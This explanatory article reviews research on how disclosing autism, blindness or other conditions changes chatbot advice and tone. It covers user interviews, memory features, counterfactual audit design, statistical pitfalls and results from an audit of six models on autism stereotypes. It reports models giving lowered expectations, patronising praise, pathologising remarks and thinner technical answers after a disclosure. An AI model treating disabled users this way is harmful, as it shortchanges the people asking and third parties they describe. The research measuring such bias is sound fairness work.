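# How disclosed disability or diagnosis changes language model advice, tone and expectations

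## What counts as a change in treatment after a disclosure?

People ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which run on large language models, about work, health, money and other people. Some users mention that they are autistic or blind, or that they have been diagnosed with depression. Others mention someone else's disability or diagnosis, such as a teacher who wants a lesson plan for a pupil with dyslexia. These details can change the answer, and researchers in human-computer interaction and AI fairness try to measure how.

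A worker asks a chatbot, "My coworkers are going for drinks tonight and I'm worn out. Should I join them, or say no and rest?" A second worker types the same words with "I am autistic" in front. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (Wohn, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) audits the advice that models give with and without that sentence, and this dilemma is reworded from one in the paper. The two answers could recommend different things. They could also make the same recommendation but differ in their reasons, in how much detail they give, or in whether they open with praise, mention the noise of the bar or mention a therapist. The second answer might attribute the tiredness to autism, where the first attributed it to a long day. Some of the difference could also be chance, since a chatbot rarely gives exactly the same answer twice.

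A disclosure is any statement in the model's input that a person has a disability, a diagnosis or a neurodivergent identity. "Neurodivergent" describes people whose minds work differently from what their society treats as normal. In *Autoethnographic Insights from Neurodivergent GAI “Power Users”*, Glazko, Cha and colleagues (2025) include autism, ADHD, dyslexia and some mental health conditions under this term.

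*I Am Not a Kiddo!* (Upadhyay, Verma and colleagues, 2026) bases its tests on the difference between disclosing something and asking for something. A user who mentions being blind and using a screen reader (software that reads the screen aloud) has shared a fact about themselves but has not asked for an easier explanation. In some prompts, the disclosure comes in an earlier turn, such as a question about screen reader shortcuts, and a technical question follows in the same chat.

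### The user and the person being discussed

A user disclosure is something people disclose about themselves, whether in the question, an earlier turn or a stored profile. A third-party description is a disclosure about someone else. A teacher gives one when asking for goals for a pupil with ADHD, and a recruiter may give one unintentionally by pasting in a CV that lists a disability scholarship.

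Users can correct an assistant, but this takes effort, and they can only correct what they notice. Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026), in *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States about what they tell AI assistants, and four described correcting the assistant on the spot and moving on. Upadhyay and colleagues call the effort an "inclusion tax". A disabled user who gets a less complete answer has to ask again for the full one, leave the disability out next time, or accept the answer they got. Users never see the answer they would have got without the disclosure, so they may be annoyed by a patronising remark but not notice that a paragraph is missing.

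The pupil and the job applicant usually have no such chance, because they never see the prompt or the answer and may not know that anyone used a chatbot. The applicant just hears nothing back. The teacher or recruiter who reads the answer has less reason to object, especially if it matches what they already believed about dyslexia or autism. A mild bias in a third-party case can therefore do more harm than an obvious one in a conversation with the person concerned.

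### Lowered expectations, shifted register, pathologising

The worker and the drinks will do for examples of all three; the replies here are invented.

An answer shows lowered expectations when it treats the person as able to do, learn or cope with less than they have indicated. For example, a worker who said they were tired might be told, "A night out is probably too much for you, so aim for a quick hello at work instead," even though they never said that a night out was too much.

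Register is how a reply addresses the reader, including its vocabulary, formality, warmth and amount of explanation. It has shifted if the autistic worker reads "Well done for asking, that was really brave!" and the other worker gets a plain answer, even if the recommendation is the same. A reply's tone, whether chirpy or sober and respectful, is a poor guide to whether it contains everything the person needed.

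Pathologising means treating ordinary behaviour, feelings or choices as symptoms of a condition. An example is "Feeling drained after work is a sign of autistic burnout." This is the hardest of the three to judge from a single answer, because that sentence might be useful to somebody who has wondered for years why work drains them every day, but it is an unrequested diagnosis for somebody who just had a long day.

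Sometimes the best answer does change after a disclosure. Five of the people Taheri and colleagues interviewed complained that they had stated a physical limit and got advice that ignored it. One, who has muscular dystrophy and uses a power wheelchair, mentioned feeling unwell and got the suggestion to get up and take a walk. Another, who cannot stand, had named their condition, spinal muscular atrophy, while researching a medication, and got a warning not to stand up too quickly. These users wanted an accommodation, which is a change that removes a barrier without altering the person's goals or the standard of the answer. Counting differences between answers is not enough to tell accommodation from bias.

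### The medical and social models of disability

Two older ideas about disability lead to different views of what a good answer is. The medical model places the problem in the person, who should manage or reduce it through therapy, counselling or training. The social model places it in the barriers and attitudes around the person, and asks the workplace or society to change. Under the medical model, a good answer to the tired worker would favour tips on getting through an evening in a loud bar. Under the social model, it would be more likely to question why the team only meets in bars, and might suggest proposing a lunch. *It's the only thing I can trust* (Jang, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) sets out both models and adds that the social model would generally reject the premise of using technology to help people deal with other people, since it puts the work back on the disabled person.

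In one study, autistic workers and a job coach judged a chatbot's advice differently. Eleven workers sent questions about communication at work to a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4 and to a graduate student posing as a second chatbot. Nine preferred GPT-4. The coach, a counsellor who prepares neurodivergent people for employment, read the transcripts. She found much of the advice close to her own, but too optimistic about how bosses react and likely to leave people unsure what to do when a conversation didn't go as expected.

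Jang and colleagues, who say they subscribe to the social model, interpret this as a contrast between a practitioner with broadly medical-model goals and users who wanted support that took their perspective seriously. That contrast is a little too neat. The counsellor also complained about advice to start by "being approachable", which tends to mean making eye contact and laughing at people's jokes, and which assumes a non-autistic reader. A supporter of the social model could have made the same complaint. Still, the study raises a real difficulty for anyone grading chatbot answers, because the person who asked and the professional who works with people like them may disagree about which answer is good.

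### Why people tell a chatbot, and why some do not

Most evidence on motives comes from small groups of willing users, so it is more useful for understanding why people disclose than for estimating how many do.

Choi and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Wohn and colleagues, found that some autistic users felt they had to mention their autism to get advice that applied to them. Carik and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Large Language Models Through a Neurodivergent Lens*, gathered some 55,000 posts, comments and replies from Reddit communities for autism, ADHD, social anxiety and dyslexia, and read 1,653 of them closely. Some posters similarly found ChatGPT's answers too "neurotypical", meaning written for and from the point of view of people who are not neurodivergent, and they traded prompts that worked better. One autistic poster had rewritten a popular "life coach" prompt because it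 made the chatbot ask a string of questions, and being questioned made their mind go blank. But the complaint was uncommon. By the paper's percentages, about one item in 75 from the autism communities and one in 60 from the ADHD communities was about neurotypical bias.

Far more of the material was about company and comfort. Emotional well-being accounted for 28% of the autism items and 34% of the social anxiety items, and posters repeatedly mentioned the idea of a listener who does not judge. Glazko and colleagues, eight neurodivergent people with computing backgrounds, reported the same after each kept a diary of their own chatbot use for a month in 2024. They valued being able to talk about a difficult period without triggering an unwanted intervention (in a university, a friend or adviser may have a duty to report), and several wrote that using a chatbot kept them from feeling like a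 burden. Five of Jang's eleven participants said they had no one to turn to about communication at work. One had stopped asking her husband because his reactions hurt.

A blind participant in Taheri's study said that rideshare drivers sometimes cancel when the participant mentions being blind and asks them to call out on arrival, whereas a chatbot does not cancel.

People can like a chatbot without disclosing a diagnosis to it. Only two of Jang's eleven participants told GPT-4 that they were autistic, although the researchers had assured them that nothing would be shared with their employer. Other people talk to a chatbot before they are diagnosed, when they have only a suspicion to disclose. *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (2026), a study of autistic users, lists exploring or confirming an autistic identity among the main benefits they saw in ChatGPT. One user it quotes worked out that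 they were autistic this way and got a professional diagnosis a year later.

Many users who disclose a disability leave out the diagnosis. When asked whether they had told an assistant about their disability, six of Taheri's twelve participants first described an instruction they had given it, such as to avoid stray asterisks because a screen reader will read them aloud, or to put commands in a box for copying. One had told ChatGPT about their wheelchair to get suggestions for accessible outings, but had never named the condition behind it. Participants gave a diagnosis when the question was medical, or when they hoped it would save them from explaining their needs. The participant with spinal muscular atrophy assumed the assistant would infer from the name alone that they could not stand. An experiment whose prompt says only "I am autistic" therefore doesn't test how a good share of these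 users disclose, which is by stating a need without the label.

People who don't disclose a disability to a model may fear how it will respond or what could happen to the data the company keeps. Some of Choi's participants expected the usual stigma from a model if they told it about their autism. One of Taheri's participants, who has multiple sclerosis and an anxiety disorder, uses ChatGPT without an account so that it cannot build up a picture of them and then, as they put it, "give me an evaluation of who I am". One of Glazko's co-authors worried that someone might break into OpenAI and take the chat histories. A participant in Taheri's study had written their disability into an assistant's settings to avoid explaining it every time. When the company behind one of their assistants quickly rejected them for an internship, they wondered whether someone there had looked at that information.

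Taheri and colleagues use this distinction well. Six of their participants found it freer or easier to disclose to an assistant than to people. They were thinking mainly of the assistant itself, which they could tell without social consequences. Three disclosed less to an assistant than to a person they trusted, because they were thinking of the firm behind it. A few had no reason to disclose. One participant with hearing loss, for example, pointed out that hearing loss makes no difference in a typed conversation.

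### How memory and profiles carry a disclosure

A disclosure now often outlasts the conversation in which the user made it. Users can write standing instructions that apply to every chat, and *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (2026) describes people including their neurotype and preferences there to avoid answers that are too neurotypical. Assistants also have memory features that save details from one conversation and use them in later ones, though the user may never have asked for this. Taheri and colleagues cite an analysis of 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users, which found that the system had created 96% of the entries without a request from the user and that 35% of the users had entries containing health-related information.

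Seven of the twelve interviewees welcomed having the model remember their disability because they didn't have to explain themselves again, which especially helps people who type slowly. But the model also brings up the stored information where it isn't relevant. The participant with muscular dystrophy once mentioned that caregivers help in the mornings. Since then, every reminder to drink water has come with advice to have a caregiver loosen the bottle cap, even when no caregiver is there. The participant has given up correcting the model and scrolls past the advice. The same participant asked for somewhere to have dinner with a friend and was told that the options did not fit a diet they had discussed in a separate chat, which they had set up to keep that subject apart.

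Memory can also lead an assistant to confuse the two kinds of disclosure. A participant who does research for clients found that an assistant had begun to treat a client's details as the participant's own, even naming employers the participant had never worked for. If one of those details had been a diagnosis, the assistant would have turned a third-party description into a false user disclosure.

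Users can also disclose a disability without stating it. A blind participant who edits transcripts about blindness with ChatGPT could not remember ever telling it about their blindness, and thought it had inferred this from the transcripts. So even when a question about mortgages doesn't mention disability, the model may receive information about the user's disability along with it, and the user cannot always tell. One of the twelve participants, who had taken care never to disclose anything, learned only during the interview that assistants keep a memory.

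## How do researchers isolate the effect of a disclosure?

Researchers send a model two prompts that differ only in the disclosure, called a counterfactual pair, and compare the answers. A counterfactual audit repeats this comparison for many questions. The method resembles older hiring experiments, in which economists sent employers matching CVs under different names. The hard part is showing that the disclosure caused the difference in answers, rather than chance or something else that changed along with it.

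### Building the audit

Wohn and colleagues wrote an everyday dilemma for each of 12 stereotypes about autistic people that earlier research had documented. Each dilemma had two options, such as joining coworkers for drinks or going home to rest. Six models each wrote 20 variations of every dilemma, and the audit used these 120 versions per stereotype instead of the originals so that the results would depend less on the researchers' phrasing. The team also checked that the trait behind each stereotype affects the advice models give on its dilemma.

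The control prompt contains only the dilemma, and the disclosure prompt adds one of five phrasings of "I am autistic" before it. The team adapted these phrasings from the language guidelines of two professional and charitable bodies.

A model chooses its words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At a temperature of 1.0, which Wohn and colleagues used, the same prompt can get "join them" on one run and "go home" on the next. They therefore ran each dilemma ten times per condition, with two runs for each of the five phrasings and ten for the unchanged control. That makes 1,200 answers per condition for every model and stereotype. Finally, researchers count how often the model recommends each option and test whether the counts differ by more than chance would explain.

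Upadhyay and colleagues generated only one answer per condition, at a temperature of 0.4, and relied on 500 questions to average out the randomness. This can work for an overall average, but it can't show whether the disclosure caused the difference between the two answers in any single pair.

### Where to put the disclosure

The simplest place to put a disclosure is directly before the question. Ten of Upadhyay and colleagues' 26 disclosures are prefixes, such as "I have dyslexia." A prefix changes very little else in the prompt, but few people open a physics question that way, and a model may treat the sentence as a request to adapt the answer.

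The other 16 disclosures appear in an earlier turn, which is closer to how people use chatbots but adds a lot of other text. Some of the earlier turns about autism, ADHD or dyslexia also mention a preference for plain or structured language, which a model could reasonably apply to its next answer. Upadhyay and colleagues therefore treat the sensory and motor disclosures as their main test.

Researchers can put the disclosure in a short biography that imitates a stored user profile. Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, added "I have a mental health condition" to the end of a few lines about a job and hobbies.

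A disclosure can also describe someone other than the user. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) told four models to act as a middle school English teacher and give feedback on 600 essays by American eighth-graders. They added a line about the pupil to the prompt, such as "The student has a learning disability designation." The essay stayed the same, so the pupil's work could not explain any change in the feedback.

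An audit's findings can depend on where the disclosure appears. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) signalled age, gender and race to seven models in six ways and looked for differences between groups in 24 combinations of task and attribute. They found significant differences in 20 of the 24 when the user's message stated the attribute, and in 9 when the signal was an earlier conversation by a real person from the group. They found a significant difference in only 1 when the signal was a name in the system prompt (the instructions an app gives the model before the chat starts). They suggest that models treat an explicit statement as a sign that the user wants a tailored answer, and that text closer to the question has more influence. The influence of position is unsettled, since they note that an earlier study by Neumann and colleagues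 (2025) found more bias from the system prompt than from the user's message.

Weeber and colleagues did not test disability. But most disability audits use explicit statements, so the effects these audits find may be near the high end of those in ordinary chats.

### What each control rules out

The usual control is the question with no personal details. Comparing it with the disclosure version shows the total change, but not which part of the added text caused it. Other versions of the prompt can narrow this down, as in these invented examples for the tired worker.

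| Version of the prompt | If the answers change as much as they do after "I am autistic", the cause may be |
|---|---|
| The same question, sent again | Chance |
| The same question, reworded | Any edit to the text |
| "I work in an office and I like films," then the question | Any personal detail |
| An earlier turn about printer settings, then the question | Any earlier conversation |
| "I have asthma," then the question | Any mention of health |

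Researchers can test several wordings of the disclosure to check whether an effect depends on a particular phrase. If "I am autistic" changes the advice and "I'm on the autism spectrum" does not, they have found an effect of the phrase and cannot yet attribute it to disclosing autism.

Few audits include all of these. Yildirim includes a neutral biography without the mental health sentence and, for three models, versions that disclose a physical disability or a chronic illness instead. Upadhyay and colleagues report larger changes when the disclosure comes in an earlier turn than when it comes in a prefix, but their control has no earlier turn, as they acknowledge. Some of the extra change could come from having any previous conversation. A control with a neutral earlier conversation, such as one about printers, would have shown how much.

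The study by Tan and colleagues has a similar gap. They compare feedback for a "low achievement" pupil with feedback for a high achiever, so both prompts include a description of the pupil. For learning disability, however, the comparison prompt has no information about the pupil. The differences they find for learning disability could therefore be partly an effect of including any description at all.

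### Would any rewording have done the same?

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When they kept the original gender and reworded one sentence of each question instead, the model changed its answer on 14.1% of them. Researchers who ran only the first test could naturally have reported a gender effect.

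They also re-examined a published study of triage advice, which had reported that two Llama 3.1 models were sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests showed a larger effect than rewording did. All five were on the smaller model and involved adding exclamations and emphatic words, and none involved gender.

Repeating the same prompt is a weaker check than rewording it, because a model can answer one fixed text consistently and still change its answers when the text changes slightly. Yang and colleagues found that the edit had a larger effect than the variation between repeated runs in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, but 12 of those 14 effects were no larger than the effect of rewording.

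The amount of rewording also affects how many answers a model reverses. The smaller model reversed 6% of its answers on whether a patient could manage at home when a paraphrase changed 5% of the text, and 14% when it changed 60%. Yang and colleagues therefore match each paraphrase to the size of the edit under test. A disclosure usually adds a sentence instead of replacing words, so the closest match is probably their other baseline, which adds an irrelevant sentence at the start: "A family member came with me to the appointment." Yildirim's neutral biography is a similar control, but the controls in the audits by Wohn and Upadhyay add no text.

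Some effects do pass this test. When the question was whether the patient was male, swapping the gender reversed 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger one's, far more than rewording did. The method also detected a small bias in how two Qwen3 models told professors from nurses, although the bias was too small to change many answers. However, paraphrases sometimes change the meaning, which makes the baseline too high. An effect that fails the test looks no bigger than the effect of rewording, but it may still exist.

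Sensitivity to wording is mainly a reason to doubt small effects in disability audits. Wohn and colleagues found that disclosing autism moved one model's advice on social invitations by almost 60 percentage points, which is hard to attribute to wording. Without a reworded control, a shift of three or four points could easily be due to wording alone.

In *Say It Another Way* (2025), Chataigner, Ma and colleagues reworded a multiple-choice test of stereotyping. Gemma 3 12B's overall accuracy changed by less than 1%, but its accuracy on the disability questions fell by 7.34% when the rewording switched sentences between active and passive. That figure needs some caution because fewer than half of the active-passive rewordings that passed the automatic filter also satisfied human checkers.

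*Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), which tests how models' decisions in dilemmas shift when the models are told who is involved, has a more reassuring result. Repeating part of the test with other wordings changed the size of the bias but not its overall pattern. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) likewise finds that group differences remain when natural paraphrases replace fill-in-the-blank sentences, but at roughly half the size. It measures these differences in the models' internal representations, so the reduction may not be the same in their answers.

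The biggest challenge is that different signals of the same trait can have opposite effects. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent 14.8 million requests for health, salary and legal advice to three models, including GPT-5.2. They signalled the user's race through a first name, an explicit label, an earlier conversation or dialect. In eight of the nine combinations of topic and model, at least one signal favoured Black users while another favoured White users. Signals of gender also had opposite effects in eight of the nine. An audit that used a single signal for race would have given a different result from the majority of signals about a third of the time.

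A user can signal a disability by saying "I am autistic" or "I use a screen reader", or through a remembered remark about caregivers. These signals could affect a model differently, and many users only ever give signals like the second. Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing several realistic signals and reporting each result separately instead of averaging them, which seems right for disability too.

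### Turning answers into numbers

A forced choice is the easiest outcome to count, and its meaning is clear because the model recommends either going out or staying in. But it leaves out the model's reasons and tone. It also rules out the advice many people would give the tired worker, which is to go for one drink and leave early.

Researchers can use distinctive-word analysis to compare open-ended answers. Tan and colleagues pooled the feedback written for one kind of pupil, did the same for the comparison group, and looked for words that were unusually common in one pool. For each word, they calculated the log-odds in each pool (the logarithm of how often the word appears relative to all other words) and took the difference. They then divided the difference by its standard error to get a z-score.

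Suppose two pools are equally long, and "great" appears 60 times in one and 30 times in the other. The difference in log-odds is about 0.69, and the z-score is about 3.1. A word that appears twice in one pool and once in the other has the same difference in log-odds, but its z-score is only about 0.6 because a single extra use could easily be chance. The method also adds a prior, in the form of extra counts based on how common each word is in both pools combined. These extra counts pull the estimates for rare words towards no difference.

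Tan and colleagues kept words that appeared at least 30 times and had a z-score above 1.96 or below -1.96. If they tested 2,000 words, about 100 would pass that z-score by chance, so it helps that they then focused on words that stood out in more than one model. They also read the words in context, since a list can't show whether "great" opened a real compliment or softened a criticism.

Word lists can also measure tone directly. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues, 2026) audited career advice for differences by age, gender and nationality. It counted polite phrases, negative words and hedges such as "might" per 100 words, and used a standard tool to score sentiment (how positive the text sounds). The prompts asked for answers of 120 to 150 words in a fixed format, which makes the counts comparable but also prevents the model from giving one group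 a shorter or thinner answer, a difference that a disability audit may be trying to detect. In answers this short, one extra "might" raises the hedging rate by about 0.7 or 0.8 per 100 words.

Sentiment is a poor measure of respect because patronising praise, such as "Well done for asking, that was really brave!", is very positive. A regard score comes closer because it measures the attitude a text expresses towards a person or group, not its general mood. For example, a sad obituary can still show high regard. But patronising praise may also get a high regard score.

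Readability formulas don't measure technical content. The Flesch–Kincaid grade, which estimates the years of schooling a text requires, uses only the average number of words per sentence and syllables per word, so a model can remove every equation from an answer and leave the grade almost unchanged. Upadhyay and colleagues found roughly this in physics.

Researchers also measure content retention, which is how much of the control answer's notation, technical vocabulary and detailed explanation also appears in the disclosure answer. This treats the control answer as the standard, so a short, correct disclosure answer counts as a loss even when the control answer is wordy and unfocused.

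A second language model can act as a judge and grade thousands of open-ended answers cheaply. Yildirim's judge, GPT-4o, was not given the user's biography. If a judge's input includes "I have a mental health condition", its own stereotypes may affect the grade. Even without the biography, the answer itself may mention the disclosure, and the answer's style can also affect the grade.

Human raters notice condescension that a word list would miss, but they are slow and expensive, and their backgrounds can affect their ratings. Upadhyay and colleagues recruited 100 students and professionals with relevant backgrounds, but they were not certified experts in every field they judged. Disabled users might rate the same answers differently, as the autistic workers and the job coach did when they disagreed about GPT-4's advice. Raters who compare two answers side by side also see how the answers differ,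 which users never see.

### Relative gaps need absolute figures

Wohn and colleagues summarise each comparison as a relative gap. They take the difference between the two rates at which the model recommends an option and divide it by the larger rate:

gap = |rate with disclosure − rate without| ÷ the larger of the two rates

If a model recommends staying home 5% of the time in one condition and 10% in the other, the ratio of the two rates is 5 ÷ 10 = 0.5. Rates of 40% and 80% give the same ratio, but the disclosure then changes the advice for 40 people in every 100 instead of 5.

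The gap also depends on which option researchers count. When 5% and 10% of answers recommend staying home, the gap is 5 ÷ 10, or 0.5. The other 95% and 90% recommend going out, and counting those answers gives a gap of 5 ÷ 95, or about 0.05.

A large gap can reflect either a large or a small difference in rates. The highest gap in the audit was 0.79, for Claude 3.5 Haiku and social invitations, where the model advised declining in 74.4% of answers with the disclosure and 15.5% without. Rates of 4.8% and 1% would also give a gap of 0.79. The formula also drops the sign, so readers can't tell from the gap alone which condition had the higher rate.

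### The noise floor

Two sets of answers to the same prompt will differ a little, and this difference is called the noise floor. Researchers have to show that the disclosure changes the answers by more than that. Random variation mostly cancels out in ordinary averages, but it cannot cancel out in some other scores.

Upadhyay and colleagues score the loss of mathematical notation with a formula that counts only losses:

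loss = max(0, 1 − density with disclosure ÷ density in the control)

Density here is the amount of notation relative to the length of the answer. If the answer after the disclosure has more notation than the control, the loss is zero, not a negative number.

Suppose that the disclosure does nothing at all, and that every answer has a density of either 8 or 10, at random and with equal chances. There are four equally likely pairs:

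| Control | With disclosure | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 8 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.2 |

The average loss is 0.2 ÷ 4 = 0.05, even though the disclosure had no effect. Adding questions doesn't help, because the average converges to 0.05. If the densities were 5 or 10 instead, the average would be 0.125.

When a score can't go below zero, an average above zero is no evidence of an effect, even with a narrow confidence interval. Researchers can address this by running the control twice, calculating the "loss" between the two sets of control answers, and checking how far the loss under disclosure exceeds it. Upadhyay and colleagues could not do this because they had only one answer per condition. Their averages include an unknown amount of noise, although noise may not explain all of them. Reporting the plain difference in density, which counts gains as well as losses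 and averages exactly zero in the example, would also avoid the problem.

The relative gap also ignores direction, so it has the same weakness in small samples. With ten runs per condition, a model that recommends staying home once in one condition and twice in the other has a relative gap of 0.5.

In *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens*, Xu and colleagues (2025) use a method for comparing long answers that accounts for random variation between them. Their method splits each answer into separate claims and checks which claims in one answer support those in another. It then tests whether answers to different groups are less alike than answers to the same group. An audit of disclosures could use the same comparison, with repeated control answers as one group.

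### Many answers to the same question

Upadhyay and colleagues put 500 questions to five models with each of 26 disclosures, which produced 65,000 pairs of answers. The 130 pairs for one question tend to resemble each other, because some questions call for long derivations that a model can easily cut and others need hardly any notation. Differences between questions accounted for nearly half of the variation in the content score, a within-question correlation of 0.45. By a standard formula for clustered data, the 65,000 pairs therefore carry about as much information as 1,100 independent ones.

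A test that ignores this will produce significant results too easily. Upadhyay and colleagues accounted for it by resampling whole questions, a method called a clustered bootstrap. The computer draws 500 questions at random from the original 500, allowing repeats, and keeps all the pairs for each one. It calculates the average score and repeats the process until it has 5,000 averages. The middle 95% of those averages gives the confidence interval. Because each question's pairs stay together, the interval reflects how much the result would change with other questions of the same kind. Resampling doesn't remove the noise floor, which is present in every resample.

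Wohn and colleagues used chi-squared tests, which treat the 1,200 answers in each condition as independent even though they come from 120 dilemmas. This hardly matters for a difference as large as the one between 74.4% and 15.5%, but it makes the smallest significant differences less certain.

Yildirim also analyzed the results in pairs, but with a different test. If the disclosure had no effect, a model would be as likely to do better with it as without it on any given task. The test therefore flips the sign of each task's difference at random, many times, and counts how often the average is as large as the real one. Yildirim also corrected for the number of tests. In an audit with 72 comparisons, like Wohn and colleagues', three or four false positives would be expected at the usual 5% threshold even if disclosures had no effect.

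### Invented prompts and real conversations

A carefully controlled audit can still test a situation that rarely occurs in real use. Users seldom ask for one-word answers, and many have a stored profile or months of earlier chats. Researchers also usually send prompts straight to the model, without the instructions, memory and filters that a company adds in its app.

*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) distinguishes bias against text in African American English from bias against Black Americans. An audit can show the first with prompts that software has rewritten into the dialect, but it needs prompts that people wrote to show the second. Similarly, putting "I am autistic" in front of a model-written dilemma tests how a model reacts to that sentence, but autistic users may phrase their questions differently, give more background or never use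 the word "autistic".

Some audits use real conversations. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) draws on a public collection of 8,011 conversations between 1,396 people and 21 models, and tests whether signs of identity in people's writing affect later answers. The conversations are only partly natural, because the organisers told people to discuss their values or something controversial in many of them. Weeber and colleagues took their human chat histories from the same collection, but neither audit is about disability.

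Real conversations also make causes harder to separate, because two people's chats differ in topic, length and mood as well as in who wrote them. Tonneau and colleagues point out that this problem grows as the signals become more realistic. A short label is easier to isolate than a real chat history, but less natural.

Tan and colleagues' design partly avoids this problem, since the essays are real and only the description of the pupil is invented. Researchers could do the same for user disclosures by collecting real questions from consenting disabled people, keeping the disclosures as they phrased them, and sending each question to a model with and without the disclosure. The audits by Wohn, Upadhyay and Yildirim all took their questions or tasks from researchers, models or existing test collections.

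## Does saying "I am autistic" change the advice a model gives?

Saying "I am autistic" changes the advice a lot on some questions. In Wohn's audit, every model tested became much more likely to tell a tired worker to skip drinks with colleagues once the worker disclosed autism. On other questions, such as whether to attempt a hard problem at work, the disclosure made almost no difference.

Wohn and colleagues collected about 345,000 answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek-V3. All six date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and the first three were their makers' small, cheap models.

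### From stereotype to dilemma

The team began with a 2016 survey by Wood and Freeth, which asked students without autism which traits they associated with it. More than half mentioned poor social skills. The team then added stereotypes from research on the press, film and autistic people's own experiences, making a list of 12: poor social skills, introverted, difficult, dangerous, low intelligence, weird, obsessive, aromantic (uninterested in romance), unemotional, creative, honest and mean. Some are flattering, and some have a well-known opposite. For example, "autistic" is used as an insult meaning stupid, but autistic characters in films are often geniuses.

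Each stereotype became a "Should I do A or B?" question, where the better option could depend on whether the user has the trait. The tired worker's question covers introversion. In the one for "obsessive", friends are choosing a film, and the user can suggest a favourite they have seen ten times or go with a friend's new suggestion. In the one for "poor social skills", a friend is upset after a breakup, and the user can offer comfort or suggest a therapist.

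Besides the disclosure and the control, the audit had two conditions to validate the dilemmas, in which the user claimed either the stereotyped trait or its opposite. If a model tells autistic users to stay home more often than other users, that could have many causes besides a belief that autistic people are introverted. The team therefore checked whether the same model, given the same dilemmas, advised self-described introverts differently from self-described extroverts. If it did, and disclosing autism moves the advice in the same direction as claiming introversion, the model is at least treating the autistic user as it treats an introvert. If claiming the trait makes no difference, the dilemma can't test the stereotype.

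Of the 72 combinations of stereotype and model, 64 passed this check. Only "mean" failed in most models, with a significant difference in two of the six.

### The invitation to drinks

The table shows how many answers out of 1,200 advised declining the invitation. The team used five wordings for each trait, so "introverted" also covers "shy", "timid", "reserved" and "antisocial".

| Model | User says they are extroverted | User says nothing | User says they are introverted | User says they are autistic |
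|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 62 | 186 | 675 | 892 |
| GPT-4o mini | 237 | 447 | 650 | 922 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 337 | 475 | 602 | 1,009 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 166 | 482 | 889 | 889 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 205 | 404 | 491 | 735 |
| Qwen3 235B | 334 | 530 | 658 | 895 |

Claude 3.5 Haiku changed most, by about 59 percentage points (a relative gap of 0.79). The relative gap in the other five models ranged from 0.41 to 0.53.

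Claude 3.5 Haiku stands out because it so rarely advised declining when users didn't disclose autism. After a disclosure, it gave this advice about as often as Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 235B did, and less often than GPT-4o mini or Llama 4 Scout. Across the six models, disclosure made the advice about 2.4 times as likely, but without Claude 3.5 Haiku the figure is about 1.9.

In five models, disclosing autism had a larger effect than claiming to be introverted, and in Gemini 2.0 Flash the two effects were equal. If the models had only inferred that an autistic user was probably introverted, the disclosure should have had the smaller effect, since that inference can be wrong. Some of the difference may come from the choice of trait words, because a model might encourage a "timid" user to go. But the gap in Llama 4 Scout, 1,009 answers against 602, suggests that the model was also responding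 to something other than introversion. It might associate autism with exhaustion or with trouble in noisy places, and both would be reasons to skip a bar after a long day.

### Familiar choices, dates and confrontations

Three other dilemmas produced significant shifts in at least five of the six models. The percentages below show how often each model recommended the option, without and then with the disclosure.

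| Model | Suggest the familiar favourite | Stay home instead of going on a date | Confront someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 62 → 93 | 39 → 57 | 65 → 52 |
| GPT-4o mini | 59 → 94 | 29 → 46 | 55 → 58 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 24 → 79 | 49 → 69 | 68 → 64 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 64 → 95 | 29 → 33 | 61 → 56 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20 → 73 | 24 → 30 | 67 → 57 |
| Qwen3 235B | 23 → 60 | 33 → 40 | 66 → 56 |

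The shifts towards familiar choices are about as large as those for the invitation. Disclosure raised recommendations of the familiar choice by at least 31 points in every model, and by more than 50 in Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3. Gemini 2.0 Flash recommended something new in 59 answers after disclosure, down from 435. As with the invitation, "autistic" had a stronger effect than the trait words, which here included "obsessive", "fixated" and "inflexible".

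Wohn and colleagues describe this as advice to avoid new things, and group it with declining invitations as the safer, more conservative choice. That is debatable in the film dilemma, because a user who suggests a favourite is asking the whole group to watch it rather than giving way to a friend's idea.

The effect on dating was smaller, from 6 to 20 points, and was significant in every model except Gemini 2.0 Flash. The trait words for "aromantic" are also a strange mixture, including "ugly" and "unattractive" as well as "asexual" and "loner". Telling an "ugly" user to stay home is unpleasant, but it is little evidence of how a model treats people who don't want romance.

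The confrontation results are poor evidence that the models treated autistic users as dangerous, which is the stereotype they were meant to test. In the original dilemma, a stranger bumps into the user and doesn't apologise, and the user can demand an apology or let it go. Disclosing autism made five models less likely to recommend confronting the stranger. But Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3 were more likely to recommend confrontation to users who called themselves "dangerous" or "violent" than to users who called themselves calm. In Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 235B, these traits made no significant difference. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the only model in which autism and the dangerous traits both significantly reduced recommendations to confront.

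### Where disclosure did little, or made the advice bolder

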